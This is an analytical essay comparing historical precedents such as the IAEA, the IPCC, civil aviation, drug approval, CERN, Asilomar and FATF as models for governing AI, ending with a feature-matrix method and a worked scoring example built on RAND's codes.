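# Comparing Historical Precedents for Governing AI

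## The precedents and why the choice between them matters

People who write rules for artificial intelligence (AI) often borrow from precedents, meaning earlier technologies and the institutions that governed them. The most common are nuclear weapons, climate science, civil aviation, medicines, particle physics, biotechnology and the internet. Their institutions have very unequal powers. The nuclear agency sends inspectors into countries' nuclear plants, while the climate panel writes reports and cannot compel anyone to act. Choosing a precedent therefore settles a good deal of policy before anyone has argued about AI itself. In 2023, a few months after ChatGPT had made AI a political subject, prominent people made that choice in at least four different ways.

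### The rival proposals of 2023

Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, made the best-known proposal in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), published on 22 May. They expected the world to need "something like an IAEA" (International Atomic Energy Agency) for future AI systems far more capable than any that then existed. An international authority would oversee any project above some threshold of capability or compute (computing power and the chips that supply it). It could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. Companies and open-source projects below the threshold would not need licences or audits. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, soon supported the proposal, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial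 Intelligence* (2024).

Two months earlier, LAION, a non-profit that publishes open training data, had asked for nearly the opposite. In *Petition for keeping up the progress tempo on AI research*, Schuhmann, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) called for a publicly funded laboratory on the scale of CERN, the European centre for particle physics. It would run at least 100,000 top-end AI chips and release its models as open source. They worried that universities, agencies and nations were coming to depend on a few large corporations. They thought slowing research down would backfire, because companies and states would continue out of public view. The idea was older than the petition. CLAIRE, a European network of AI researchers, dates its own campaign to 2018 on its page *CERN for AI*.

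In October 2023, Mustafa Suleyman, who had co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, who had run Google, called for a climate-style panel on AI in *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (Suleyman and Schmidt, 2023). They argued that lawmakers had a "basic lack of understanding" of AI and needed an impartial account of it before they regulated. Eight days later, a larger group that included Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, published design principles for such a panel in *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023). They wanted the panel to establish facts and have no regulatory or policymaking authority.

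The aviation version had less famous backers but a more detailed institutional design. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions' compliance with international standards for civilian AI. GovAI's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* lists the bodies they modelled the scheme on, including the UN's aviation and shipping agencies.

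Some people wanted several of these in turn. In an interview, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed starting with something like the climate panel, then adding a CERN for AI safety, and perhaps one day an IAEA that "actually audits these things". OODA Loop's *AI risk must be treated as seriously as climate crisis* excerpts the interview. Fudzilla reported that he also said none of the comparisons was "directly applicable" to AI.

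Three years on, politicians still use the same models. In September 2026 a candidate for UN Secretary-General called for AI to be regulated like nuclear weapons, according to Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026). Later that month leaders and ministers from 21 countries, along with the European Commission, called for mandatory testing before release, as is required for medicines. They also suggested a possible new international body to set standards and verify compliance, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The United States and China did not sign. In November Guterres asked countries to produce a global framework for AI risks within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026).

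### What each precedent governed, and how

Nuclear technology is dual-use, meaning it has peaceful uses and uses that can cause serious harm. The IAEA dates from 1957, as International Business Times' *OpenAI's Altman Wants International Body Akin To Nuclear Watchdog IAEA* notes, and since 1970 it has worked alongside the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). Under the treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and in return the five recognised nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament and share peaceful nuclear technology. The IAEA verifies the first promise through safeguards, which are accounting and inspections to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. It cannot itself penalise a state that cheats, but it can report the state to the UN Security Council.

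For climate change, the usual model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN bodies set up in 1988 and which now has 195 member states. It produces scientific assessments, which are formal, periodic reviews of what researchers know about a risk, written by experts for governments. It does no research of its own and recommends no policy. Thousands of scientists contribute, governments approve the final text, and a full round of assessment takes six to seven years, according to the Carnegie Endowment.

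Civil aviation is regulated at two levels. Internationally, the 193 member states of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which began work in 1947 under a 1944 convention, agree on technical and safety standards. ICAO audits governments, while national authorities regulate airlines and manufacturers. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, certifies each aircraft design before it may carry passengers and can ground a fleet afterwards. An airline that breaks the rules can lose access to every member's airspace, which gives the standards more force than ICAO's own powers would.

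Drug regulation is a precedent set by national law rather than by treaty. In the United States, companies need premarket approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which judges the evidence for a new drug before it can be sold. Congress required manufacturers to submit evidence of safety in 1938, after a toxic medicine killed more than a hundred people. In 1962, after thalidomide caused birth defects, it also required proof that the drug works. The FDA can refuse a product, demand further trials or withdraw an approval.

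CERN is a physics laboratory, not a regulator. According to Chatham House, scientists including Niels Bohr lobbied European governments after the Second World War for a joint laboratory to help rebuild the continent's science, and CERN was founded in 1954. Member states pay for machines that few of them could afford alone. Its founding convention rules out military work and commits it to publishing its results.

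Biotechnology is among the precedents because of a meeting at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. About 140 people, most of them scientists, gathered to discuss recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. Leading researchers had called a halt to some experiments the year before. The participants agreed that most work could resume under containment that matched the estimated danger, and in 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned this into guidelines that bound the laboratories it funded. Stricter rules came later, including the Cartagena Protocol of 2000, a treaty on moving living modified organisms across borders.

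The internet's standards bodies exercise the least control of any of the precedents. The Internet Engineering Task Force, founded in 1986, publishes technical standards that people adopt because they want their equipment to work with everyone else's. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, a non-profit founded in 1998, coordinates domain names with advice from a committee of governments. Neither body decides which products may go online. That fits a policy of permissionless innovation, under which anyone may release a product without prior approval and the law deals with harm afterwards.

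### What an analogy asserts

AI and nuclear technology are both dual-use. That is a resemblance, and nothing about institutions follows from it, since chemistry and lorries are dual-use as well. An analogy makes a further claim: that AI is like the precedent in the respect that made the old institution work, so that a lesson carries over. Maas (2023), in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, repeats a definition of analogy as a comparison "with a resulting predictive or explanatory effect", and prediction is what separates it from a likeness. (Maas goes on to use "metaphor" and "analogy" more or less interchangeably, on the ground that people seem to process them in similar ways.)

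Much of OpenAI's proposal for an AI equivalent of the IAEA concerns how powerful superintelligence would be, which supports the resemblance to nuclear weapons. But the analogy depends on a single sentence, which suggests that tracking compute and energy use "could go a long way". Nuclear safeguards are feasible because uranium and plutonium are physical, scarce and countable. Inspection might also work for AI if the inputs to dangerous AI are countable, but otherwise it fails, however dangerous the systems turn out to be.

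Maas writes that a metaphor cannot really be "wrong", only more or less suitable for some purpose. That seems right for "AI is a black box". But a precedent comes with a forecast that can be false, for example that inspectors would notice a hidden project or that rival governments would sign a common report. Ho (2023), in *Exploring institutions for global AI governance*, more cautiously writes that analogies are a useful start, but that AI will be unlike aviation, particle physics or nuclear technology.

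### Where metaphors act on policy

Maas's review gathers evidence that comparisons influence a technology's treatment long before anyone drafts a treaty. It distinguishes five stages.

1. Invention and investment. In the early 1950s Soviet campaigners branded cybernetics a bourgeois pseudoscience, and Marxist-Leninist philosophers rejected the likening of people to machines. Soviet science came to regard computers as "tools to think with" and put its effort elsewhere than into thinking machines. Its Academy of Sciences did not recognise the label "AI" until 1987.
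2. The study of a technology's effects. The comparison between software code and legal text encouraged legal scholars to examine code for its social meaning as well as its technique.
3. The regulatory agenda. Campaigners against blinding lasers and antipersonnel mines dwelt on the injuries these weapons inflict, which strengthened the push for bans. The same kind of appeal has done less for the campaign against "killer robots".
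4. The making of policy. Officials who think of AI as a product turn to product-safety law. That law fits poorly where the risk arises during development, or where the harm is to a fundamental right and no consumer has suffered an injury in the usual sense.
5. Legislation and the courts. Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act protects online services from liability for what their users post. A court that likens a chatbot to a search engine may extend some of that protection to it, while a court that regards the chatbot's answers as the company's own content would leave the company liable.

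Comparisons with the IAEA, the IPCC or CERN belong to the fourth stage. According to Maas, they affect which AI problems seem to need global governance, whether a new organisation looks necessary and whether founding one looks feasible.

The review also contains an atlas of 55 analogies for AI, sorted by whether they concern what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what they use it for or what side effects it has. They include brain, alien, stochastic parrot, slave, judge, pollutant and the new electricity. The atlas lists the policy concern each analogy tends to raise. For example, comparing AI to nuclear weapons can draw attention to arms races and proliferation, while comparing it to electricity can draw attention to broad access and who gains from it. Even "frontier AI", now the usual name for the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, has an entry, because a frontier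 suggests wild and unregulated country.

Most of the 55 analogies for AI, such as the comparison to aliens, have no institution behind them and so no record of governance to examine. Precedents are the minority that do have a record. This makes them easier to test, but probably also more persuasive than they deserve to be, because a working agency with a budget and a headquarters looks like proof of concept.

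Maas cites a 2011 experiment on how metaphors affect people's views on crime. Participants who read about crime as a "beast" favoured law-and-order responses, while those who read about it as a "virus" gave more weight to measures like those used in public health. A majority in both groups still preferred law and order, though it was smaller in the virus group. This counts against the idea that whoever names the precedent wins the argument. But the participants were only giving opinions on crime, and a ministry that already has a template for a new agency is in a different position. A modest shift is also enough to decide the matter where opinion is evenly split.

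### A diagnosis and a remedy in one package

Each of these institutions was created to solve a particular problem. The larger risk is that people who model AI governance on one of them tend to assume that AI poses the same problem.

| Precedent | Diagnosis that comes with it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards | A dangerous project could go ahead unseen | Inspect and restrict everything above a threshold |
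| Climate assessment | Governments do not understand what is coming | Publish regular, impartial reports |
| Aviation | Products cross borders and safety rules differ | Agree on standards and audit each country |
| Drug approval | Sellers gain by releasing products before the risks are known | Demand evidence before sale |
| CERN | Too few institutions can afford the equipment | Build a shared public laboratory |
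| Asilomar | Researchers cannot yet judge their own experiments | Pause, then resume under containment |
| Internet standards | Early control would block useful inventions | Permit release and deal with harm later |

Several of these diagnoses could be true of AI at once, but their remedies are harder to combine. LAION's laboratory, with its 100,000 chips, might well exceed the threshold in OpenAI's proposal, and the inspectors in that proposal would then have the power to stop the laboratory from publishing its models, which is the purpose of building it. The panel that Suleyman and colleagues described would, by design, lack the powers that make up an IAEA. The panel and an IAEA could coexist as separate bodies, as Hassabis suggested, but a government that founded only the panel, believing it had dealt with AI, would have nobody to enforce rules.

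The proposers' own positions are also relevant. A group that publishes open data identified corporate dominance as the problem and proposed open public models. Suleyman, who was running an AI start-up at the time, warned against rushing into "over-regulating" and proposed a body without regulatory powers. These connections don't refute the proposals, and OpenAI asked for an inspectorate that would have inspected OpenAI itself. But some proposers may have settled on a remedy before choosing a precedent to support it.

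The Carnegie Endowment observed in March 2024 that advocates in that first round had listed many institutional models but seldom examined in detail whether they fitted. It judged that the search for one global institution had by then faded, and that many people expected a regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions with no single body in charge. The literature has moved the same way. Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) records several proposals that combine parts of different precedents, and the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, has compared AI with several earlier technologies side by side. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report with Chinese and British co-leads, draws on multilateral experience from several other fields. This makes any single choice of precedent matter less, but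 each institution still has to be designed, and its designers will still copy from existing models.

Mistakes at this point are hard to undo once they are written into law. Maas describes how a law can use a term or number as a proxy for its real aim, and how that proxy can later stop serving the aim. The Outer Space Treaty forbids states to place nuclear weapons in orbit, but the Soviet Union then developed a system that could carry them through space without technically placing them in orbit. US export controls of the 1990s set thresholds for "high-performance computers" without allowing for advances in computing. OpenAI's 2023 proposal also relies on a capability or compute threshold, and would need a way to adjust it as the technology changes.

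## Deciding what a precedent is for and which ones to compare

### Likeness or function

People who propose a precedent for AI may be claiming that AI resembles an earlier technology, or that AI needs an institution to do a certain job and an existing one shows how to do it. These jobs, called governance functions, include assessing risk, setting standards, inspecting, licensing and pooling research. A precedent can be useful for one of these functions even if AI does not resemble the earlier technology.

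Money laundering is a good example because hardly anyone thinks AI resembles it. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), founded in 1989, sets standards for how countries stop criminals and terrorists from moving money. Its members are 38 jurisdictions and two regional organisations, according to the Institute for Financial Integrity. Members evaluate one another's laws and enforcement, and FATF puts countries with serious gaps on a public "grey list". A listed country commits to an action plan and typically takes two to five years to get off the list, according to U4, an anti-corruption research centre.

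Trager and colleagues drew on FATF, as well as the aviation and shipping agencies, for their International AI Organization. Like dirty money, AI can move to the country with the weakest rules. States would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could refuse to sell those jurisdictions advanced chips. Certification might require a state to write these bans into its own law. Governments would then have to act together to escape the rules, rather than to enforce them as is usual. National regulators would deal with the AI companies, so fewer outsiders would see the companies' secrets.

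Even when a precedent has the right function, we need to test whether it would work for AI. FATF's grey list puts pressure on a country by making foreign banks wary of doing business with it. The AI version would depend on officials being able to tell whether a product contains AI from an uncertified country, which is hard when the product is software that people use over the internet. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that, unlike the IAEA, FATF and the aviation and shipping agencies are not backed by a non-proliferation treaty. FATF is therefore a better model for raising the standard of national rules than for stopping a government determined to build something dangerous.

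The same body can also be a model for a different job. Responsible AI Institute's *The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a Model for the G7* focuses on the national units that use similar methods to investigate suspicious payments, and recommends that countries' AI safety institutes work together in the same way.

Microsoft came round to thinking in terms of functions after it invited experts on six international institutions to a workshop in October 2023. Its *Global Governance* (2024) concludes that the question should be "less about which institutional analogy is most apt" and more about which functions AI needs. Microsoft sells AI, and a list of functions commits it to less than an inspectorate would. The argument is still good, but much depends on who writes the list. Microsoft's list has four functions: managing global safety risks, setting standards, building scientific consensus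 and widening access. Controlling inputs such as chips is not listed separately.

### Two lists of functions

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) does include it. The paper lists eight functions, four of which concern research and its spread: supporting safety research, building consensus on opportunities and risks, developing frontier AI, and distributing access to it. The other four concern rules: setting safety standards, helping countries implement them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs.

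They also assess which goals each function serves. They judge that common standards help to harmonise regulation but do nothing about geopolitical rivalry. Only monitoring and input controls get a clear "yes" for addressing that rivalry. This is a useful check on any proposal, because a standards body modelled on civil aviation could work perfectly without affecting an arms race.

Ho and colleagues then group the functions into four possible institutions:

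- A Commission on Frontier AI would assess the science, like the IPCC.
- An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards and perhaps monitor compliance, like ICAO, FATF or the IAEA.
- A Frontier AI Collaborative would spread access to the technology, like Gavi, a partnership that supplies vaccines to poorer countries, or the IAEA's reserve of nuclear fuel.
- An AI Safety Project would pool technical research, like CERN or the fusion experiment ITER.

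*International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos 2023, Institute for Law & AI) reviews 49 proposals for new AI institutions and sorts them into seven models. It lists 35 commonly cited precedents and 24 more that Maas and Villalobos think deserve attention. The table gives a selection, with the nearest equivalent from Ho and colleagues.

| Model | Common precedents | Neglected precedents | Nearest equivalent in Ho and colleagues |
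|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus | IPCC and its biodiversity counterpart | World Meteorological Organization | Commission on Frontier AI |
| Political consensus and norms | Climate treaty conferences, OECD, G7, G20 | Codex Alimentarius (food standards) | None |
| Coordination of policy and regulation | World Trade Organization, ICAO, FATF, IAEA | European programme on cross-border air pollution | Advanced AI Governance Organization |
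| Enforcement of standards or restrictions | IAEA safeguards, nuclear export controls | Chemical weapons inspectorate, endangered species trade database | Advanced AI Governance Organization |
| Stabilisation and emergency response | Financial Stability Board, Interpol alerts | World Health Organization emergency declarations, nuclear accident notification under the IAEA | None |
| Joint research | CERN, ITER, International Space Station | LIGO (gravitational-wave observatory) | AI Safety Project |
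| Distribution of benefits and access | Gavi, IAEA fuel reserve | Clearing-house for sharing benefits from genetic resources | Frontier AI Collaborative |

The list a reader starts from affects which precedents they consider. Ho and colleagues list four institutions, with no separate one for emergencies, so a reader who started there would have little reason to look at how countries warn each other of a nuclear accident.

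The IAEA appears in four of the seven rows. "An IAEA for AI" could mean a body that coordinates national safety rules, carries out inspections, shares news of accidents or distributes access to the technology. Ian Stewart, one of the critics whom Maas and Villalobos cite, argues that inspectors cannot safeguard AI as they do nuclear material. But he sees a better model in the agency's advisory missions, which assess whether a country is ready to regulate a nuclear programme.

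Founding a new institution on the model of an old one is only one of five approaches that Maas and Villalobos describe. Governments could instead rely on national laws that have effects abroad, apply existing international law, adapt existing organisations or invent something with no model at all. Maas and Villalobos observe that states increasingly prefer to extend or adapt what they have. If the aviation agency could take on AI in aircraft, for example, nobody would need to argue that AI resembles aviation.

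### Using a precedent without copying it

Some people who invoke a precedent do not want to copy its institutions. Sophia Hatz emphasizes this point in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a systematic review of scholarship that draws lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz argues that much of the analogy's value does not depend on close similarity, in response to critics who often object that AI and nuclear technology are too different.

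For the review, Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language articles, preprints and policy reports, combining "artificial intelligence" with terms such as "arms control", "IAEA" and "atoms for peace". Hatz then screened titles, abstracts and introductions, and found further works through reference lists. To be included, a work had to focus on AI risks or governance and draw explicitly on the nuclear domain, which Hatz defined broadly enough to include the Cold War arms race. Hatz excluded works that discussed the analogy without enough engagement with a nuclear case or theory, made no explicit recommendations for AI, or argued for extending existing agreements to specific applications such as AI-enabled weapons. The remaining 43 works covered four problem areas.

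Works on the early development of a transformative technology mostly study the 1940s. Toby Ord, for example, found that Soviet spies got past even the security of the Manhattan Project, the US wartime programme to build the atomic bomb. He concluded that AI developers should not put off safety work until just before they achieve powerful AI, because leaks would keep rivals close behind and leave little time for it.

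**International security and strategy.** Stafford and colleagues built a model of technology races that combines features of arms races and patent races. In their model, investing in safety can increase overall risk because it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner.

Much of the work on international institutions and agreements concerns the IAEA and the problem of verification. Several authors propose controlling advanced chips roughly the way governments control the materials for nuclear weapons.

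**Domestic safety regulation** is the newest area, and its precedents come more from nuclear power than from weapons. Some authors want developers to prove that risks stay below a set threshold. Others borrow from nuclear liability law, which often makes the plant operator responsible for an accident, limits the liability and requires insurance.

Hatz finds three uses of the nuclear analogy in this literature that don't require AI to closely resemble nuclear weapons. First, it provides terms for discussing strategy. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which states refrain from a bid for AI dominance because rivals could attack their AI infrastructure. Second, it provides warnings. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have given an international authority control over all dangerous nuclear activity.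 The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance, according to a RAND study in the review. The study warns that AI proposals that lock in one country's lead will look just as unfair to its rivals. Third, the analogy widens the range of policies people consider. Since governments once discussed giving up control of the bomb, they could at least discuss an international monopoly over compute.

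Hatz's argument is strongest when a precedent is used to show that a policy is thinkable, since that requires only that serious people once proposed something comparable. Such a proposal doesn't show that the policy is feasible, and the Baruch Plan failed. The argument is weaker when a precedent supplies vocabulary. The term "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" implies that states will hold back, which they will do only if each can see what its rivals are building and reliably damage it. Using the term therefore means assuming that AI resembles the nuclear case in these respects. Warnings also require some likeness, because a failure is instructive only where its cause is present. If Soviet distrust of American dominance is why the Baruch Plan failed, the lesson applies to AI to the extent that one country leads and the others distrust it.

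Hatz also counts it as a valuable lesson when a successful nuclear policy turns out not to suit AI. It is one, but if every mismatch adds to a precedent's value, no precedent could ever count as unhelpful. The review's selection rules also favor finding nuclear history useful, because they would have excluded an article that argued it has nothing to teach about AI and made no recommendations of its own.

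The argument fails when someone wants to copy a design, and Hatz accepts that direct transfer requires close similarity. Much of the work on institutions and domestic regulation tries to copy designs. In one of the reviewed works, Sastry and colleagues compare chips with uranium, but note that chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive, and that the nuclear domain has no equivalent to the release of a trained model. Either difference could defeat a system of safeguards for AI, even if the nuclear vocabulary is useful.

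It also helps to describe the precedent accurately. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, disputes the common argument that nuclear technology has a hard line between peaceful and dangerous uses while AI has none. Röhrlich writes that most proliferation crises were disagreements about where the line was, and that states adopted the controls they could agree on rather than the most foolproof ones. The IAEA also changed a great deal. It adopted an early safeguards document in 1961 and gained stronger verification powers in 1997, so a copy of the original agency would be much weaker than a copy of the 1997 one.

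### Who gets on the list

People tend to choose precedents that others have already compared with AI. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a RAND report, examines nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Vermeer chose them mainly because influential people were already proposing to borrow from them, but also because they differ from one another in important ways. Trager and colleagues chose institutions that were "commonly discussed models", citing Ho and colleagues. Microsoft chose the ones that had come up in debate over the previous year.

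This is a sensible way to check claims already in circulation, but it teaches little about what usually works, because institutions often become famous by lasting. More than a third of the intergovernmental organisations founded since 1815 have ceased to exist. *The Death of Major International Organizations* (Dijkstra and Debre, 2022) found that only 21 of these were major ones, and major organisations dissolve at considerably lower rates than minor ones. A list of the IAEA, the IPCC and CERN therefore makes a new body's prospects look better than they are.

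A treaty can also last without working. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) gathered 224 studies of treaties' effects and meta-analyzed the 82 better ones. They found that international treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects, except for treaties on trade and finance and those with enforcement mechanisms.

That is a good reason to include finance in the comparison, though it does not show that financial rules would work for AI. Governments may comply with trade and finance treaties because they gain directly from them. FATF is also not based on a treaty. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses FATF as a model for overseeing compute partly because countries could align their rules without a treaty.

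Failed regimes are worth comparing because they show where governance breaks down. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) examines agreements on nuclear security, chemical weapons, biosecurity and export controls, and records the purpose, powers, governance structure and instances of non-compliance for each. *GPS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for automated policy analysis, offers some evidence that past failures help explain new ones. An automated system's accuracy in classifying how governance had failed rose from 75% to 83% when it was given historical examples from outside AI. This is a modest gain on a task that is easier than preventing failures.

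A past failure can be a useful precedent even if it only slightly resembles the case of AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) uses the example of oil and tobacco companies, which misrepresented critical data while governments were deciding what to do. The report says that AI companies do not necessarily share those industries' motives and will not necessarily follow the same course. The case for transparency requires only that companies know things about their products that regulators do not.

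Some less famous cases would test assumptions that the usual list leaves alone:

- **Chemical weapons.** The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons inspects commercial plants that make everyday products, so it is a test of whether international inspection can work inside private industry. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate. Comparing the two might show why governments accept inspection in one field and refuse it in another.
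- **Encryption.** Encryption software, like a trained AI model, is easy to copy and send abroad. The United States restricted exports of strong encryption in the 1990s and had largely given up by 2000. Vermeer advises caution about applying this governance model to AI.
- **Electricity.** RAND (2025) groups AI with electricity, metallurgy, the steam engine and the internet as general-purpose technologies, and BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* includes armed forces' adoption of electricity. Governments regulate power stations, wiring and appliances separately. Since nobody campaigns for an "electricity agency for AI", a list drawn from popular proposals omits the possibility that AI needs no single agency.

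A longer list makes cherry-picking easier. Maas and Villalobos name 59 precedents, and an advocate could probably find one to support any design. The best protection is to choose the function first, then pick cases, including failures and obscure ones, before considering which design they support. For inspection, that might mean comparing the IAEA with the chemical weapons inspectorate, the Biological Weapons Convention and the international authority proposed in the Baruch Plan, which was never created.

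### Chip, training run, model, product or use

Analysts also have to decide what to compare with the precedent. Vermeer points out that "technologies" such as AI are groups of devices, systems and technical knowledge. Vermeer limits the analysis to generative AI, but even that covers several very different things.

People who liken AI to uranium and people who liken it to electricity may both be right, because they have different parts of it in mind. With a medical chatbot, for example, a developer buys chips and uses them for a training run, which produces a model. The model consists largely of weights, the numbers learned during training. Another company builds the model into a product, and a hospital uses it to advise patients. The chips are physical and come from few suppliers, so uranium is a natural comparison. The training run is more like the laboratory experiments that worried the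 scientists at Asilomar. If the developer releases the model with open weights, meaning that anyone can download, run and modify it, encryption software is a closer match. The product resembles a medicine awaiting approval, and its use resembles the use of electricity, which needs different rules in a hospital than in a toy factory.

The proposals that Maas and Villalobos review vary in this way. One would register advanced chips, and another would require approval for large training runs and for deployments. Trager and colleagues would certify whole jurisdictions but exclude AI that states build for military or intelligence purposes. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) focuses on products. It suggests releasing them in stages, with audits and risk assessments, and cites the European laboratory for genetically modified food and feed as a useful example.

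Each unit leaves a gap. A chip register cannot track a model after someone copies its weights. A threshold for training runs weakens over time because the computing cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years, according to estimates cited by Ho and colleagues. At that rate, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $1 million four years later, and the cheaper version would fall below a threshold set for the original. Rules for "frontier" models have a similar problem. Ho and colleagues observed in 2023 that the previous year's frontier models were already outdated and widely available. Rules on products and uses take effect late, when a dangerous model may already exist.

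Each precedent also has its own unit of oversight. The IAEA accounts for nuclear material, the US aviation regulator certifies aircraft designs, and FATF evaluates countries. Evidence about one unit does not carry over to another. The IAEA's success in accounting for uranium gives some support to a register of chips but little to licensing models. The certification of aircraft designs would be a better test of licensing.

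## Scoring AI against the precedents in a feature matrix

A feature matrix scores AI and several precedents on the same features so readers can compare them. People who argue from a single precedent tend to mention the features it shares with AI and skip the rest. A matrix makes this harder because every precedent needs a score on every feature. A critic can also dispute one score without rejecting the whole comparison.

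### How to build one

1. Choose features that made a governance mechanism work. Nuclear inspectors depend on material that is physical and scarce, so the table needs a row for that. Pioneers of both nuclear physics and AI have publicly worried about what they helped to create, but no inspection or licence depends on their worries, so that likeness can stay out.
2. Code each precedent, and give a date and a sentence of evidence for each answer. The internet of 1985 and the internet of today would get different answers on several features.
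3. Code one part of AI, such as a training run or a released model. Ideally two people do this separately and then compare their answers.
4. Give each feature a weight before seeing any totals. The weights should depend on the job that the new institution has to do.
5. Compare. The simplest score for a precedent is w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … and so on through the features, where w is a feature's weight and m is 1 if AI and the precedent have the same answer and 0 if they differ.
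6. Change the doubtful answers and weights one at a time, and see whether the same precedent still comes first.

The first step, choosing the features, matters most. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Concluding Observations* compares nuclear, biological and information technology and has some good candidates. One is the range of materials and equipment needed to cause destruction. For a nuclear explosive, the key materials are few, mainly highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium. This feature affects whether there is anything to guard. Another is who the main stakeholders are. In biology and information technology, they are universities, companies and individuals. This affects whether a treaty between governments would reach the people doing the work.

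### The RAND table and its missing column

Vermeer's report for RAND includes a small matrix of its four technologies:

| Feature | Nuclear technology | Genetic engineering | Encryption | Internet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks to safety or security | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Dual use | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| High barriers for new developers | Yes | No | No | Decreasing over time |
| Physical assets that authorities can control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

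The internet gets a "No" for risks because nobody saw an overt danger to human safety or national security when it began. Encryption gets a "No" for physical assets because it consists mainly of algorithms, software and know-how, although these run on hardware. Genetic engineering gets a "No" for dual use, which looks wrong today, but according to a footnote the answer reflects biotechnology policy at the time of the Asilomar conference. Vermeer deliberately leaves out synthetic biology and biological weapons.

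He writes that these are only some of the features that matter, and that he chose them because each is shared by one or more of the examples. This is a weaker test than the one in the first step above, because four technologies can share a feature that had nothing to do with how well anyone governed them.

The table has no column for AI because Vermeer thinks AI has too many applications, with different users, costs and risks, to have a single set of answers. He gives three scenarios instead.

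In the first case, AI poses serious risks, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and involves physical assets that authorities can monitor and control, so elements of nuclear governance may be useful. A body like the IAEA might help if all parties agree on the need to reduce certain risks, but Vermeer doubts that speculative or ambiguous risks will produce that agreement. The body would also have to assure countries that they could benefit from AI without building their own research infrastructure.

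In the second scenario, AI poses minimal risks and the internet is the better precedent. Governments would fund promising work that lacks commercial backing and intervene on issues such as privacy and biased decisions. Otherwise they would leave governance to private communities that set standards by consensus, if the private sector can form such communities for AI.

The third scenario is AI that poses substantial risks but has few barriers to development. In this case Vermeer favours the genetic engineering model, in which researchers work out rules through bodies they trust. For the United States he suggests the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Science Foundation and the National Academies. An international body might follow the model of the World Health Organization. The weakness of this approach is that people may never agree, especially when they disagree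 about ethics as well as technical questions.

None of the three scenarios covers dangerous AI that is expensive to develop but leaves nothing physical to monitor. That could happen if the main obstacle were scarce expertise or a secret training method rather than chips.

### A worked example

The example below scores Vermeer's codes, which he does not add up himself. It gives one point for each match and half a point where his answer is "decreasing", and it weights every feature equally.

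A frontier training run scores yes on all four features. It could produce a dangerous, dual-use model, and it needs a very large number of specialised chips, which makes it hard to compete and gives authorities something physical to control. Released open weights score yes on the first two features because they are just as risky and dual-use, but no on the other two because anyone can copy and modify them cheaply and there is no longer an asset to guard.

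| Precedent | Frontier training run | Released open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | 4 | 2 |
| Internet | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Encryption products | 2 | 4 |
| Genetic engineering, coded as not dual-use | 2 | 2 |
| Genetic engineering, coded as dual-use | 3 | 3 |

Nuclear technology is a perfect match for the training run, and encryption for the released weights. A developer may publish the weights a week after training ends, which moves the model from the first precedent to the second without changing the model itself.

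The last row shows how much the ranking can depend on one footnote. Most people today would call biotechnology dual-use, since the same techniques can serve vaccine research and weapons. Scoring it that way moves genetic engineering from a tie for last place to second place for the training run, and gives it sole second place for the released weights.

The scores also disagree with Vermeer's own scenarios. They agree on the first, where nuclear technology wins. For the second, imagine a small translation model with open weights, which poses minimal risk but has military as well as civilian uses. Its codes are no, yes, no and no. Encryption scores 3 and the internet only 2.5, although Vermeer would choose the internet. (Coding the model as not dual-use doesn't help. The internet then gets 1.5, behind encryption and genetic engineering with 2 each.)

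The feature scores and Vermeer's recommendation differ most in the third scenario, where dangerous AI is easy to build and runs on ordinary computers. Encryption matches this kind of AI on every feature, but Vermeer tells policymakers to be cautious about copying how it was governed, because US export controls did not keep it from motivated users and damaged trust in the government. He prefers genetic engineering as a precedent, although it scores two points lower on his own codes.

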